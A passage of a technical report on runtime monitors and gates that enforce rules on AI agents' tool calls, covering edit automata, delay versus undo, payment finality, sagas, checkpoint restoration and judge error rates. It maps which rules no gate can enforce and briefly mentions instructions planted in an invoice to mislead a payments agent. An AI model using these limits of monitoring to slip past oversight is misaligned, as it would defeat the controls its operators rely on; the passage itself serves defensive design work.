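- It is deferrable if it can wait for a time without changing its effect or stopping the agent.
- It is controllable if the gate can prevent it.

The table combines the first two properties and gives an ordinary tool call for each combination.

| | Can wait | Can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can undo it** | Archive last year's newsletters | Reserve the last free meeting room |
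| **Nobody can undo it** | Pay an invoice that is due on Friday | Email a supplier for a price the agent needs before it can order |

A gate can prevent all four actions, so they are all controllable. A monitor with a store can hold the newsletters and the invoice until it has more information. It can't hold the reservation, because someone else may take the room, but it can let the reservation through and cancel it later. It can neither hold the email nor cancel it after sending, so it has to send or refuse it based on the information it has now. The limit on gates is therefore hardest to escape for actions like the email.

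The theorem also covers reversible actions, because a gate can neither hold an action nor erase one from the record. Suppose a company requires every room reservation to be followed eventually by an agenda. No gate can enforce this rule soundly and transparently, even though reservations are easy to cancel. If an engineer adds a queue that holds payments after the agent requests them, the gate becomes a more powerful monitor, and the theorem no longer applies.

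### Why some actions can't wait

There are some actions that an edit automaton can't pretend to accept. Ligatti and colleagues call these actions unsuppressible and give sending an email as an example. A monitor can't pretend to send the email, wait for the program to receive a reply, check whether the program misuses the reply, and only then decide whether to send the email. The recipient is outside the monitor's control and can't reply to an email that never arrived.

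An action may have a different effect if the monitor releases it later. For example, an order to buy shares at the current price may go through at a different price. The monitor may also be unable to carry out the action itself, for example because the action requires a secret key that only the program has.

Actions that affect only the computer are easier to delay. A virtual machine can carry out a program's file operations on a private copy of the files, so that the program sees its own changes. It can then make the changes visible to others once the whole sequence turns out to be valid. Whether a monitor can delay an action therefore depends partly on how much of the outside world it can imitate.

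An action can also be undelayable because a later action needs the data it produces. In *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, Renard, Falcone and colleagues consider a program that reads a value and then displays it. If the monitor delays the read, the program has nothing to display, so a monitor that held the read until the display occurred would wait forever.

Almost every tool call by an agent has some dependence of this kind, but the agent doesn't always need the real result. An agent that gets "queued" in reply to a payment request can go on to the next invoice, but one that has asked a supplier for a price needs the price to decide whether to order.

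### Monitors that must return a result

Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, introduced mandatory results automata, which are monitors that take this dependence into account. An edit automaton can always obtain the program's next action, even if the program has received no result for the last one. Ligatti and Reddy point out that this excludes even a program that reads an input x and then outputs x. They instead assume that the program waits for a result after every action.

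Let E be the set of all actions and results. The automaton has a transition function

δ: Q × E → Q × E

which takes the current state and the event the monitor has just received. It returns a new state and an event for the monitor to send. The monitor receives actions from the program and results from the system that carries them out. In response to either, it can send an action to the system or a result to the program. It may send the system several actions in a row, waiting for the result of each, but it must answer the program before it sees the program's next request.

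One of Ligatti and Reddy's examples hides certain files from a program that asks for a directory listing.

| Event | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| list the directory | program | monitor |
| list the directory | monitor | system |
| foo.txt, .hidden | system | monitor |
| foo.txt | monitor | program |

A gate can't do this because it has to decide before the system produces the listing, so it can only let the program see every file name or none. For an assistant, the same filtering could remove private data from a document before the model reads it. In another example, when a program requests a shutdown of the computer, the monitor first shows the user a confirmation window, then either carries out the shutdown or returns an empty result to the program.

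The trace contains both what the program requests and what the monitor does, so a policy can specify the monitor's responses directly. Ligatti and Reddy therefore don't need a separate transparency requirement. They call enforcement sound if the monitor produces only traces that the policy allows, complete if it can produce every such trace, and precise if it is both sound and complete.

Ligatti gives exact conditions for each. A policy P is soundly enforceable if there is a set R of finite traces, whose members an algorithm can list, such that:

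- R contains the empty trace.
- Whenever a trace in R continues with an event that the monitor receives, either the extended trace is already in P, or the monitor has a response that makes a trace in both P and R.
- In every infinite trace outside P, the monitor at some point receives an event when the trace so far is outside R.

R describes the situations in which the monitor can always find an acceptable next step. Precise enforcement is much more demanding because, after each event the monitor receives in an acceptable trace, the policy must either require the monitor to stop or leave it exactly one acceptable response.

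Ligatti and Reddy rank these automata as more powerful than halting monitors and less powerful than edit automata. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) found that monitors that return results enforce all safety properties and some other policies, including some nontrivial liveness properties.

They can also hold a payment if the agent accepts "queued" as a result. The agent might confirm payments by calling a tool in the company's accounts system.

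1. The agent requests a payment, and the monitor stores it and answers "queued".
2. The agent requests the confirmation.
3. The monitor sends the payment to the bank.
4. The bank answers "paid".
5. The monitor sends the confirmation to the accounts system and passes the result back to the agent.

An edit automaton would release the payment and then the confirmation without waiting. Here, the monitor needs the bank's answer before it can send the confirmation. If the bank takes the money and its server then crashes, the monitor waits forever and the payment stays unconfirmed. If stopped runs count as complete, this breaks the confirmation rule, and no mandatory results automaton can both make payments and enforce the rule soundly, because the bank might never answer. If stopped runs count as unfinished, the method above is sound.

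Answering "queued" also affects what the agent does next. A careless agent that checks the account balance and sees the money still there may pay the invoice again. The monitor could return a false balance, but it would then have to keep every later result consistent with it.

Ligatti and Reddy ask whether a useful model could lie between edit automata, which never have to return a result, and their own model, which always has to. The monitor would need to know when the program is waiting for a result, and for which action. They suggest analysing the program's code in advance to find this out, though they expect the analysis to be complicated. The problem is easier for an agent whose model makes all the calls in one response before it receives any results. If a response contains both a payment and its confirmation, the monitor can see both before it carries out either. It can't see beyond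 that response, because the next response depends on the results.

### When the confirmation waits for the money

Now suppose the supplier issues the confirmation, but only after receiving the money. When the assistant requests a payment, an edit automaton stores it until the confirmation arrives. The supplier won't send the confirmation until it is paid, so the automaton never releases the payment.

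The automaton is still sound, since it never makes an unconfirmed payment. It is also transparent by the formal definition, which takes the sequence of inputs as given. If the inputs are "pay, confirm", the automaton outputs "pay, confirm". But here the second input depends on the automaton's output. Without the monitor, the supplier would have received the money and confirmed it. Because the monitor holds the payment back until it is confirmed, no confirmation ever comes and the company pays nobody.

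If the monitor answers "queued", the assistant can keep working, but the supplier still hasn't been paid. The monitor could instead send the payment at once and return the supplier's receipt to the assistant as the result. This avoids the deadlock, but if the supplier keeps the money and sends no receipt, the monitor can't prevent the violation. Any monitor must either pay on trust or not pay. The assistant would have allowed the payment to be deferred, but the supplier's rule makes it undelayable.

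To remove the deadlock, the company has to change something other than the monitor's logic. It could require approval from its own bookkeeper, who can give it without receiving the money first, or use an arrangement that payment systems provide for parties who don't trust each other.

### Why undo doesn't replace delay

If the company can reverse payments, it might try having the monitor let them all through and reverse the ones that never get confirmed. Suppose the rule becomes "every payment is eventually confirmed or reversed". The monitor lets every action through immediately but can add a reversal at any time. To be transparent, it must add nothing if the agent's own actions obey the rule.

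Suppose the agent makes a payment and then reads documents forever. After any number of reads, the agent might still be about to confirm the payment, and in that case a monitor that reversed it would interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rule. A transparent monitor therefore never reverses the payment, so the payment stays unconfirmed and unreversed, which breaks the rule.

An edit automaton succeeds without better information about whether the confirmation will come, because it keeps the money in the company's account while it waits. It can therefore wait forever without breaking the rule. With undo, the money has already left the account, so waiting forever breaks the rule.

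The monitor could reverse each payment immediately and pay again when the confirmation arrives. That works only if the company regards "pay, reverse, pay, confirm" as equivalent to "pay, confirm". The supplier would not have the money until the confirmation, so this in effect delays the payment. It leads to the same deadlock if the supplier confirms only payments it can keep.

A deadline solves the problem. Suppose the agent must confirm each payment within five further actions, and the monitor must reverse any payment still unconfirmed immediately after the fifth. By counting the actions, the monitor can detect a missed deadline and reverse the payment without interfering with a compliant run. The agent can also continue working, which it couldn't do under a gate that enforces the five-action rule by blocking.

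A gate with replacement can imitate this by replacing the agent's next proposal with the reversal. But if the agent proposes nothing after the fifth action, the gate has nothing to replace, and the payment is not reversed. Undo is therefore reliable only if the monitor can act without waiting for the agent.

### Events that the gate can only observe

Most companies would set the deadline in hours, and neither a gate nor a halting monitor can stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues determine exactly what a monitor can enforce when it can observe some events but not prevent them. Their basic monitor halts the system to prevent a violation. They also describe one that, like a gate, answers each request with "permit" or "deny" and lets the system try something else after a denial.

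Two of their examples involve a clock that produces a "tick" after each unit of time. One policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent failures or ticks, but it can block logins until enough ticks have passed, so the policy is enforceable. The other policy requires the system to answer each request with a delivery within three time units. After three ticks without a delivery, the trace is still acceptable, but the next tick violates the policy. The monitor can't prevent that tick, so this policy isn't enforceable.

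Both policies are safety properties in the ordinary sense, because every violation shows in a finite trace. Basin and colleagues therefore need a stricter notion of safety. Let U be the set of traces that can occur at all, such as those in which time never stops, and let O be the set of events the monitor can only observe. A policy P is safe relative to U and O if every trace in U that violates P has a prefix u such that

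- u doesn't end with an event in O, and
- no continuation of u is in both P and U.

In other words, the monitor must be able to stop any event after which the trace can no longer satisfy the policy. If an algorithm can decide which finite traces belong to U, they prove that a policy P is enforceable if and only if it is safe in this sense, it contains the empty trace, and an algorithm can decide which finite traces have a continuation in both P and U. If the monitor can stop every event and every trace is possible, these conditions are the same as those for halting monitors in the 2005 theory.

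No gate can enforce the rule "confirm every payment within 24 hours". With one tick per hour, an unconfirmed payment violates the rule at the 25th tick. When only ticks follow a payment, the empty prefix and the prefix "pay" are both good, since a confirmation can still follow, and every longer prefix ends with a tick. So no prefix meets the definition's requirements. Blocking the assistant's other actions after 23 hours wouldn't produce a confirmation. A gate could refuse all payments from the start, but it would then block the ones that somebody was going to confirm on time.

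To tell whether a gate can enforce a rule with a clock in it, one can look at the event that completes a violation.

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Enforceable by a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every payment within 24 hours | a tick | no |
| Make no new payment while an older one is more than 24 hours unconfirmed | a payment | yes |
| Make no payment without an approval from the past 24 hours | a payment | yes |
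| Send nothing after the user revokes access | an email or a transfer | yes |

The second rule works like the ban on logins after a failure. It can't get the first payment confirmed, but it limits how much money the company can have outstanding with suppliers who don't respond. The gate can enforce the revocation rule even though it can't control the revocation, because it needs to stop only what the assistant does afterwards.

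Basin and colleagues also consider a policy in which every action has a matching undo action, and after a failure the system must undo everything in reverse order before it continues. Suppose the system carries out two actions, fails, undoes the second action and then fails again. The second failure violates the policy, because the system should have undone the first action next. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them. So even when every action can be undone, a complete recovery isn't guaranteed, because the recovery can fail too.

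Before deployment, an algorithm can check whether some policies are enforceable. This problem is PSPACE-complete for policies described by a finite automaton and EXPSPACE-complete for a logic with numerical time limits, so the check may require a great deal of computation in the worst case. The check is simple if the automaton is deterministic. The delivery policy fails it because its automaton has a state in which the next tick leads to rejection. If policies may also use a stack, as the undo policy does to record the order of actions, no algorithm can check them all.

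### When something happens during the delay

An event that the monitor can't prevent may also occur while the monitor is holding a payment. Suppose the assistant pays an invoice, the user then revokes the assistant's access, and the bookkeeper confirms the payment an hour later. This sequence obeys both the confirmation rule and the revocation rule, since the payment came before the revocation. But an edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation, and it can't hold back the revocation. It would then have to either release the payment after the user had revoked access or block a payment that obeyed both rules.

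Renard and colleagues weaken transparency for this reason. Their standard, compliance, requires the monitor to keep controllable events in their original order and to pass on uncontrollable ones as soon as they arrive. A controllable event may therefore come out after an uncontrollable one that originally followed it. The monitor may also hold a controllable event forever, so it can withhold the payment and satisfy both rules, although the supplier never gets paid.

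Their monitors also account for uncontrollable events that haven't happened yet. In one example, programs may write to a shared storage device only after authentication, while the device is unlocked, and at least two time units after the last unlocking. If a monitor controls only the writes, it can store a write and schedule it for two time units after the device unlocks. If the device locks again before then, the monitor has to compute a new time. Before releasing anything, it has to check every sequence of uncontrollable events that could follow, because one of them might lead to a violation it could no longer prevent.

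Whether an event is controllable depends on where the monitor is. Renard and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's spoilers, the panels that reduce its lift. A monitor at the spoilers can block an unsafe movement, but it can't stop the pilot from giving the command. Likewise, only a gate on the model provider's server could prevent web searches that run there.

### Degrees of control

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, divide actions more finely, by whether the monitor can stop an action and whether it can add one that the program didn't request.

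| | Monitor can add it | Monitor can't add it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can stop it** | Fully controllable, such as opening a file | Suppressible, such as sending an email |
| **Monitor can't stop it** | Insertable, such as an extra delay before a request | Observable |

The monitor has the most control over fully controllable actions and the least over observable ones. Suppressible and insertable actions come between them, and neither ranks above the other. (Khoury and Hallé call the first kind simply "controllable", which for them includes the ability to add the action.)

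Khoury and Hallé classify sending an email as suppressible, whereas Ligatti and colleagues use it as an example of an unsuppressible action, because the two papers define suppression differently. For Khoury and Hallé, a monitor suppresses an email if it prevents the program from sending it. Ligatti and colleagues also require the monitor to make it appear to the program that the email has been sent, so that the monitor can later send or discard it. A gate can therefore block an email even when nobody can defer it in this way.

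If the monitor must leave compliant traces unchanged, the earlier results for halting monitors are the special case in which every action is suppressible, and those for edit automata are the special case in which every action is fully controllable. When every action is only observable, the monitor can enforce only the policy that allows everything.

Khoury and Hallé also show that mixed cases are more restrictive than they may look. Every action between a payment and its confirmation has to wait with the payment, so those actions must be fully controllable too. If the assistant has to email a colleague and read the answer before it can confirm the payment, that email alone prevents the monitor from using its store.

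A monitor that can add actions but can't stop or delay any can enforce a different set of policies. Khoury and Hallé consider a loose standard under which added actions don't count as interference as long as all the program's own actions remain. Under this standard, the monitor can enforce a policy if the policy contains a stricter one that is both a liveness property and a renewal property. "Every payment is eventually confirmed or reversed" is itself both if one confirmation or reversal covers all earlier payments. The monitor can therefore enforce it by adding a reversal immediately after every payment, but then suppliers would never keep any money. Khoury and Hallé acknowledge that the standard may be too permissive to be realistic and call for a definition of enforcement that limits how far a monitor may alter a run.

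They also prove that giving the monitor more control over an action never makes an enforceable policy unenforceable. More control doesn't always make more policies enforceable, though they describe any such improvement as doing so. Suppose a monitor can stop payments, reads and confirmations but can't add any of them. If it gains the ability to add reads, it still can't enforce the confirmation rule, because it can't send a payment that it has held. It would also need to be able to add payments.

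## Payments and other tool calls: how delay and undo are built in

Some payment systems can hold a payment, which a gate can't do itself. They split the payment into two steps and move the money only at the second, so the gate can run its final check later, with more information. Other systems let the payer claim the money back, but many offer neither option.

### When a bank transfer becomes final

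The second Payment Services Directive (European Union, 2025) generally bars a payer in the EU from cancelling a transfer once the payer's bank has received the order, though businesses and their banks may agree on other terms. An ordinary transfer can take until the next business day to arrive, but the payer needs the banks' agreement to cancel it during that time.

A company can give itself time to cancel a payment by dating the order ahead. If the assistant orders a transfer on Monday for Friday, the company can cancel it until the end of Thursday. A gate could replace every immediate transfer with a dated one, though this would reduce transparency somewhat. However, a dated transfer goes out unless somebody cancels it, so if the monitoring software crashes on Wednesday, the supplier still gets the money.

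The cut-off for revoking a payment can also come earlier if an agent pays through a payment initiation service, a company that places orders with the payer's bank for them. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, cites the directive's rule that the payer can't revoke such an order after consenting to it.

Instant transfers leave almost no time to stop a payment. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the payee's bank must make the money available or reject the transfer within ten seconds. According to OeNB's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a guide from Austria's central bank, these payments settle immediately at any hour of any day. The payer can still ask for the money back, and the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer Inter-PSP IGs 2025* (2025) include recall messages for this, but the request may be refused. Mambu's *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*, from a vendor of banking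 software, describes a limit of one recall per transfer, even if the first is refused.

The directive also treats a transfer as correctly executed if it reaches the account number that the payer gave. If an attacker plants a false account number in an invoice and the assistant uses it, the payer's bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it isn't liable for the transfer. Checking the payee before payment therefore protects the payer better than complaining afterwards. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name since October 2025, and a gate could use the result to decide whether to allow the payment.

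An April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU would require the payer's bank to look for signs of fraud before it executes a payment, which in effect adds a second check at the bank. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote on the package, most of which wouldn't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

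American law sets a similar limit. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers, a sender can cancel a payment order if the bank learns of the cancellation in time to act before accepting the order. After that, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it. Payments on the two American instant systems, FedNow and RTP, are final. Regulation E generally lets consumers who send money abroad cancel within 30 minutes of paying if the recipient hasn't yet received the money.

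### Direct debits, cards and cryptocurrency

Payers have stronger rights when the payee collects the money by direct debit. Under the European Union's directive, the payer can cancel the payment until the end of the business day before the collection. For eight weeks after a euro direct debit, the payer can normally claim a refund from the bank without giving a reason, even if the payee objects.

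A card payment often has two steps. The seller first asks the bank that issued the card to authorise an amount, and the bank places a hold on that amount without paying it out. The seller later requests the money, a step called capture. If the seller doesn't capture the payment, the hold expires, often after about a week, though the period depends on the card network and the type of purchase. When the final price isn't known in advance, as with a hotel bill, EU law allows the bank to block only an amount the payer has agreed to. The bank must release the blocked funds without undue delay once it learns the exact price.

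After capture, the seller can give a refund, which is a new payment in the other direction. If the seller refuses, the buyer can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back through the card network. The buyer needs a recognised reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and the seller can contest the claim. Refunds and chargebacks return only the money, so the seller still has any private information that came with the order.

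No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Bitcoin records transactions in groups called blocks. Before a transfer enters a block, the payer can sometimes replace it by offering a higher fee for a conflicting transfer. Once it is in a block, each further block makes a reversal less likely. An Ethereum block normally becomes final after about 15 minutes. The recipient can send the money back but doesn't have to. The parties can create a delay by paying into a program that releases the money only when some condition holds.

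| Payment | What the gate gains |
|---|---|
| EU transfer, immediate or instant | neither delay nor undo |
| EU transfer dated ahead | delay, if something can send the cancellation |
| EU direct debit | delay, then undo of the money for eight weeks |
| US business transfer | neither, once the bank has accepted the order |
| US consumer transfer abroad | undo for up to 30 minutes |
| Card hold followed by capture | delay until the hold expires, if the capture passes through the gate |
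| Card payment after capture | undo of the money in some cases |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | neither, unless the parties add a delay |

### One purchase of 400, made in two ways

Suppose the assistant wants to buy a printer for 400 from a supplier that won't confirm an order without some assurance of payment. With a direct transfer, the company faces the same deadlock as before, because it must either pay before the supplier confirms or go without the printer.

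Now suppose the company buys through a marketplace that places a hold on the company's card and takes the money only when the assistant asks it to. The assistant has one tool to place the hold, authorise, and another to take the money, capture. Calls to both pass through the gate.

| Event | Direct transfer | Hold, then capture |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant commits 400 | the supplier has the money | the company has the money but can't spend it |
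| The supplier confirms | nothing more to pay | the gate allows the capture |
| The supplier never confirms | the company has to ask for its money back | the gate blocks the capture and the hold expires |

If the capture counts as the payment, the gate can enforce "confirmation before payment". The shortest bad prefix is "authorise, capture", and the gate needs one bit per purchase to detect it. The gate could also enforce this rule for direct transfers, but only by blocking every purchase from this supplier, which waits for the money before confirming. The hold removes this deadlock because the supplier can rely on it and confirm before receiving any money.

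A gate still can't enforce "confirmation some time after payment", because it can't make a supplier confirm after the capture. But a deadline in hours becomes useful, because the gate can block the capture unless the supplier confirmed within, say, 24 hours of the authorisation, even though it can't make the supplier meet that deadline.

The company can't spend money while it is on hold. If its card has a limit of 1,000, two holds of 400 leave only 200, so a third printer has to wait even if one of the suppliers never answers. A hold may also expire before the confirmation arrives. If it lasts seven days and the confirmation comes on the ninth, the gate would allow the capture, but the bank may no longer honour it. The assistant then has to authorise the purchase again, and the bank may decline.

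Holds also complicate the daily cap. If the gate counts money only at capture, the assistant can authorise 600 for Ana twice, and the gate will block the second capture after Ana has already confirmed both orders. If the gate counts holds instead, it has to subtract 600 whenever a hold expires. A gate can do this, but the counter can then go down as well as up, so the rule falls outside the class of policies that Ray's algorithm can analyse.

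In an ordinary shop, the seller sends the capture. A gate on the buyer's side can observe the capture but not stop it, so the last action it can control is the authorisation. The delay between authorisation and capture is useful on the seller's side, where a gate can stop the seller's own agent from charging a customer before the goods are ready.

### Real actions, output commit and sagas

Database researchers faced the same problem before AI agents existed. In 1981, Jim Gray, who did much of the early work on transactions, classified actions by what a system must do if a transaction fails.

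- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no repair.
- Protected actions, such as changing an account balance in the database, are ones the system can and must undo.
- Real actions, such as dispensing cash, are ones nobody can undo.

The usual solution is to leave real actions until the end. A cash machine's system first permanently records the change to the account, then dispenses the money. This works because nothing else in the transaction depends on the cash being dispensed. It doesn't work for real actions that can't wait, such as sending an email when the agent needs the reply to continue.

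A related problem occurs when a system recovers from a crash by returning to a saved checkpoint. Restoring the program doesn't undo what it has already done in the outside world, such as dispensing notes from a cash machine. Researchers call this the output-commit problem. Before the system sends any output to the outside world, it must save enough information to recover the state from which it sent that output. For an agent, this information has to include the model's choice, because the model may choose differently the second time. Without that record, an assistant that pays supplier R, crashes and restarts from before the choice might pay supplier L as well.

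Waiting until the end also becomes impractical when a task takes days. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a saga, a series of shorter transactions T₁, …, Tₙ. Each one except the last has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system carries out either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it has to give up after step j,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

For example, an assistant organising a dinner might reserve a room, order the food and email the invitations. If the caterer declines the order, the assistant cancels the room. It should send the email last, because that step is the hardest to undo and no later step can fail after it.

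### Why a compensating step isn't an undo

A compensating step adds an action to the trace without removing any. Suppose the assistant sends Ana 1,200 in one day and she returns 200. The trace still breaks the daily cap, because its bad prefix remains. The company could instead cap the net amount at the end of the day, but it would then depend on Ana to return the money in time.

People and other programs may also act on the first step before the compensation arrives. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensation for every action that changes an outside system, but acknowledges that nobody can unsend an email. It also notes that several agents may have to coordinate their compensations. If one agent orders goods and another resells them, cancelling the order leaves the second agent with nothing to deliver.

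Compensation also needs permission. If the user revokes the assistant's access halfway through a saga, the revocation rule forbids the email that would cancel the caterer. In the Five-Plane design, permission for an action also covers its compensation if the condition for the action later fails. A company that wants the same effect has to write an exception into the revocation rule, and a gate can still enforce the rule with that exception.

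The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it coded, about 6%. It found none that evaluated rolling back a tool's effects after the agent had lost its authority.

### Systems that stage, compensate or roll back tool calls

Several recent designs treat local changes differently from external ones. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into transactions. If a transaction fails, the system restores local files and settings to their earlier state. It holds messages, network requests and other external effects until the transaction commits. Before releasing each effect, it must confirm that the effect is still waiting, that the agent has authority for it, and that the data behind it is valid. Holding effects this way is similar to how an edit automaton stores actions, and it has the same weakness when the agent needs an outside response to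 continue.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect reversible only if the agent's own software can restore the earlier state without outside help. That makes emails, public posts, cryptocurrency transfers and deletions from a remote store irreversible. Reversible calls go through a buffer, which either commits the change or discards it, while irreversible ones follow a separate procedure. Under this definition, card payments are also irreversible, because a refund needs the seller or the bank. But the definition doesn't distinguish between delaying a change, such as holding a file write in a buffer, and undoing one that other programs may already have read, such as by restoring a file from a snapshot.

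*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems that let actions take effect and repair them after a failure. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) divides its work into limited transactions, each with a checkpoint. An undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions, and a severity measure determines whether the system keeps or reverts the changes.

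*Always-On Agents* considers SagaLLM's approach the most principled response to effects outside the agent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts both to find the compensating tool and to supply its inputs. A model that gets either wrong could cause harm, for example by refunding the wrong payment, so a gate would have to check compensating calls like any others. Evidence on how often such repairs succeed is hard to collect. *RAC* considered using an existing benchmark of tool failures, but it contained only read operations, which leave nothing to compensate.

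### Restoring a checkpoint after a payment

Many agent systems can save a checkpoint of a run, fork the run into alternatives, restore an earlier checkpoint and merge branches. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out when these operations are safe if some actions have already reached the outside world.

In their example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint of its workspace, obtains the school's approval, chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so software that relied on it might request approval again or pay both suppliers.

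The researchers solve this with a record that the agent can't change and a restore doesn't erase. It links every call in the workflow to an action. If a restored call refers to the approval the school has already given, the system reuses that approval. A payment to L is a different action, and the policy forbids paying both suppliers, so the system blocks it. The system can't tell these cases apart from the call's text alone, because "approve purchase" may repeat an old request or make a new one. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite decisions if the links between them differ.

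Their system treats a payment as irrevocable once it authorises the request, even if the request is still queued. This is safer than relying on someone to withdraw the request in time, but it means the system can't cancel a queued payment and choose L instead.

An edit must also leave a way to finish every result that the task still requires. The checker proceeds as follows.

1. It lists every way of completing each result that the policy allows.
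2. It removes a sequence if some beginning of it would leave a result that still seemed possible with no allowed way to finish.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing more needs removing. If any sequences remain, they are the largest set that the system can safely allow. If none remain, it rejects the edit and returns a proof.

A second example shows why looking at each result separately isn't enough. A software team can release a program normally, with approval before deployment, or in an emergency, with deployment first and a report afterwards. The policy allows both sequences but not "deploy, approve". Suppose an edit must keep both kinds of release possible. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer complete a normal release, so the checker removes "deploy, report". That leaves no way to complete an emergency release, so the checker also removes "approve, deploy" and rejects the edit.

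An ordinary gate would allow the deployment because "deploy" is a good prefix. The gate would be sound, but the agent might then be unable to finish its task. Zheng and colleagues' checker prevents this, but it requires a finite list of the calls that may follow, with their possible orders and results. A purchasing department can write such a list more easily than the user of a general-purpose assistant can.

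The researchers formalised the finite checker and the main runtime guarantee in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They also ran 19 tests and took measurements on cases with 2 to 128 results. This evidence supports the method's correctness, but it can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents restore a checkpoint and pay twice.

### How many tool calls are irreversible

The best available measurement of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who use the company's models through its public API, and used Claude to classify each call from its context. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

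They checked the classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting customers' data by hand. They also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so a call that orders a financial trade may come from a test in which no money moves. Of the calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none.

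The 0.8% is the share of calls that were irreversible, not a share of tasks or of possible losses. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one session. An assistant that mainly pays invoices would make irreversible calls at a far higher rate, and one wrong payment can matter more than a thousand file edits.

For a gate, a more useful figure would be the number of irreversible calls that also can't be delayed. An email to a customer can often sit in an outbox for an hour, so many of the 8,000 calls might be able to wait. The study considered each call separately and didn't measure this. A call can also become irreversible some time after the agent makes it. If a transfer is scheduled for Friday, the company can cancel it on Wednesday but not on Friday.

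## Whether a more capable model moves the limit

A company that wants its payments assistant to follow rules more reliably could try a more capable model, either for the agent that proposes actions or for the judge that helps the gate check them. Ray's theorem may seem to imply that neither would help, because the limit on gating comes from irreversible actions such as payments.

1. A gate has to decide on each action before it considers the next.
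2. It can't take back an irreversible action that it has allowed.
3. Whatever agent proposes the actions, a sound and transparent gate can therefore enforce only safety properties.
4. The theorem already assumes perfect answers to the oracle questions, so a better judge can't make any more policies enforceable.
5. Irreversibility, and not the capability of the model, is therefore what limits gating.

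A gate that can't hold actions back has the same limit when the actions are reversible, so irreversibility matters less here than it seems to. The theorem shows that a better agent or judge doesn't change which policies a gate can enforce. But a company also cares how often the assistant breaks a rule that no gate can guarantee, and how often the gate makes a wrong decision. Both depend on the models, so the theorem doesn't show that a more capable model makes no difference.

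### What a better agent changes

No gate can enforce the confirmation rule, because some agent might propose an endless series of payments. An assistant that always confirms its payments never does this, so the rule holds for that assistant even if the gate allows every action. A more capable agent can therefore obey rules that no gate can enforce.

*Enforcing More with Less* (Mallios, Bauer and colleagues) built this kind of knowledge into the theory of monitors. Its example is a policy that a program must eventually close every file it opens. No monitor can enforce this in general, because it can't predict what the program will do next. But the policy is enforceable for a program that always closes its files.

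They also prove that if nothing restricts how a monitor connects to a program, any policy that some monitor can enforce on one program can be enforced on every program. They package the first program with its monitor, install the package beside any other program, and ignore what the other program does. For a payments assistant, this would mean replacing the language model with a fixed script that pays and confirms. The rule would hold, but the company would no longer have the assistant it wanted. If the monitor has to deal with the program's own actions, some policies can be enforced on one program but not on all.

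Even a reliable program may stop between opening a file and closing it, for instance because the power fails. In the model that Mallios and colleagues use, a run can stop at any point, so the file policy holds for the reliable program only if we also assume that the system keeps running long enough for the program to take its next step.

A programmer can often analyse a program's code to support the claim that it always closes its files, but nobody can yet support the claim that a language model always confirms payments in this way. Testing gives weaker support. Suppose an assistant makes one payment in each of 1,000 independent test runs and confirms every one. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that makes 10,000 payments a year would have about 30 unconfirmed ones. The estimate also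 applies only to runs like the tested ones, and an attacker who plants instructions in an invoice can make a real run very different.

Ordinary software around the model can give a better justification. If the only payment tool sends the money and then issues the confirmation itself, the model cannot leave out the confirmation. The company then relies on the tool's code, which its programmers can check, and the model's capability no longer matters for this rule.

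*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) compared a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-5.2, behind the same four gates. Each agent ran five times on each of 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. The gates rejected at least one call in 83 of GPT-4o mini's 250 runs and in 43 of GPT-5.2's. Some of these rejections were mistakes, so the counts don't exactly measure attempted violations, but they suggest that the stronger agent still attempted some violations, though fewer than the weaker one.

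The weaker agent was also inconsistent. Without gates, it succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all five runs for only 8.0% of tasks, even at the model's least random setting. One good run is therefore poor evidence that an agent will always behave well.

### Misses and false blocks

For the private-data rule, the gate relies on a judge instead of an oracle. The judge gives each email a score s between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks an email to an unapproved recipient if s is at least some threshold θ. The gate then has two error rates:

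- the miss rate β(θ), which is the share of violating emails with s < θ
- the false-block rate α(θ), which is the share of compliant emails with s ≥ θ

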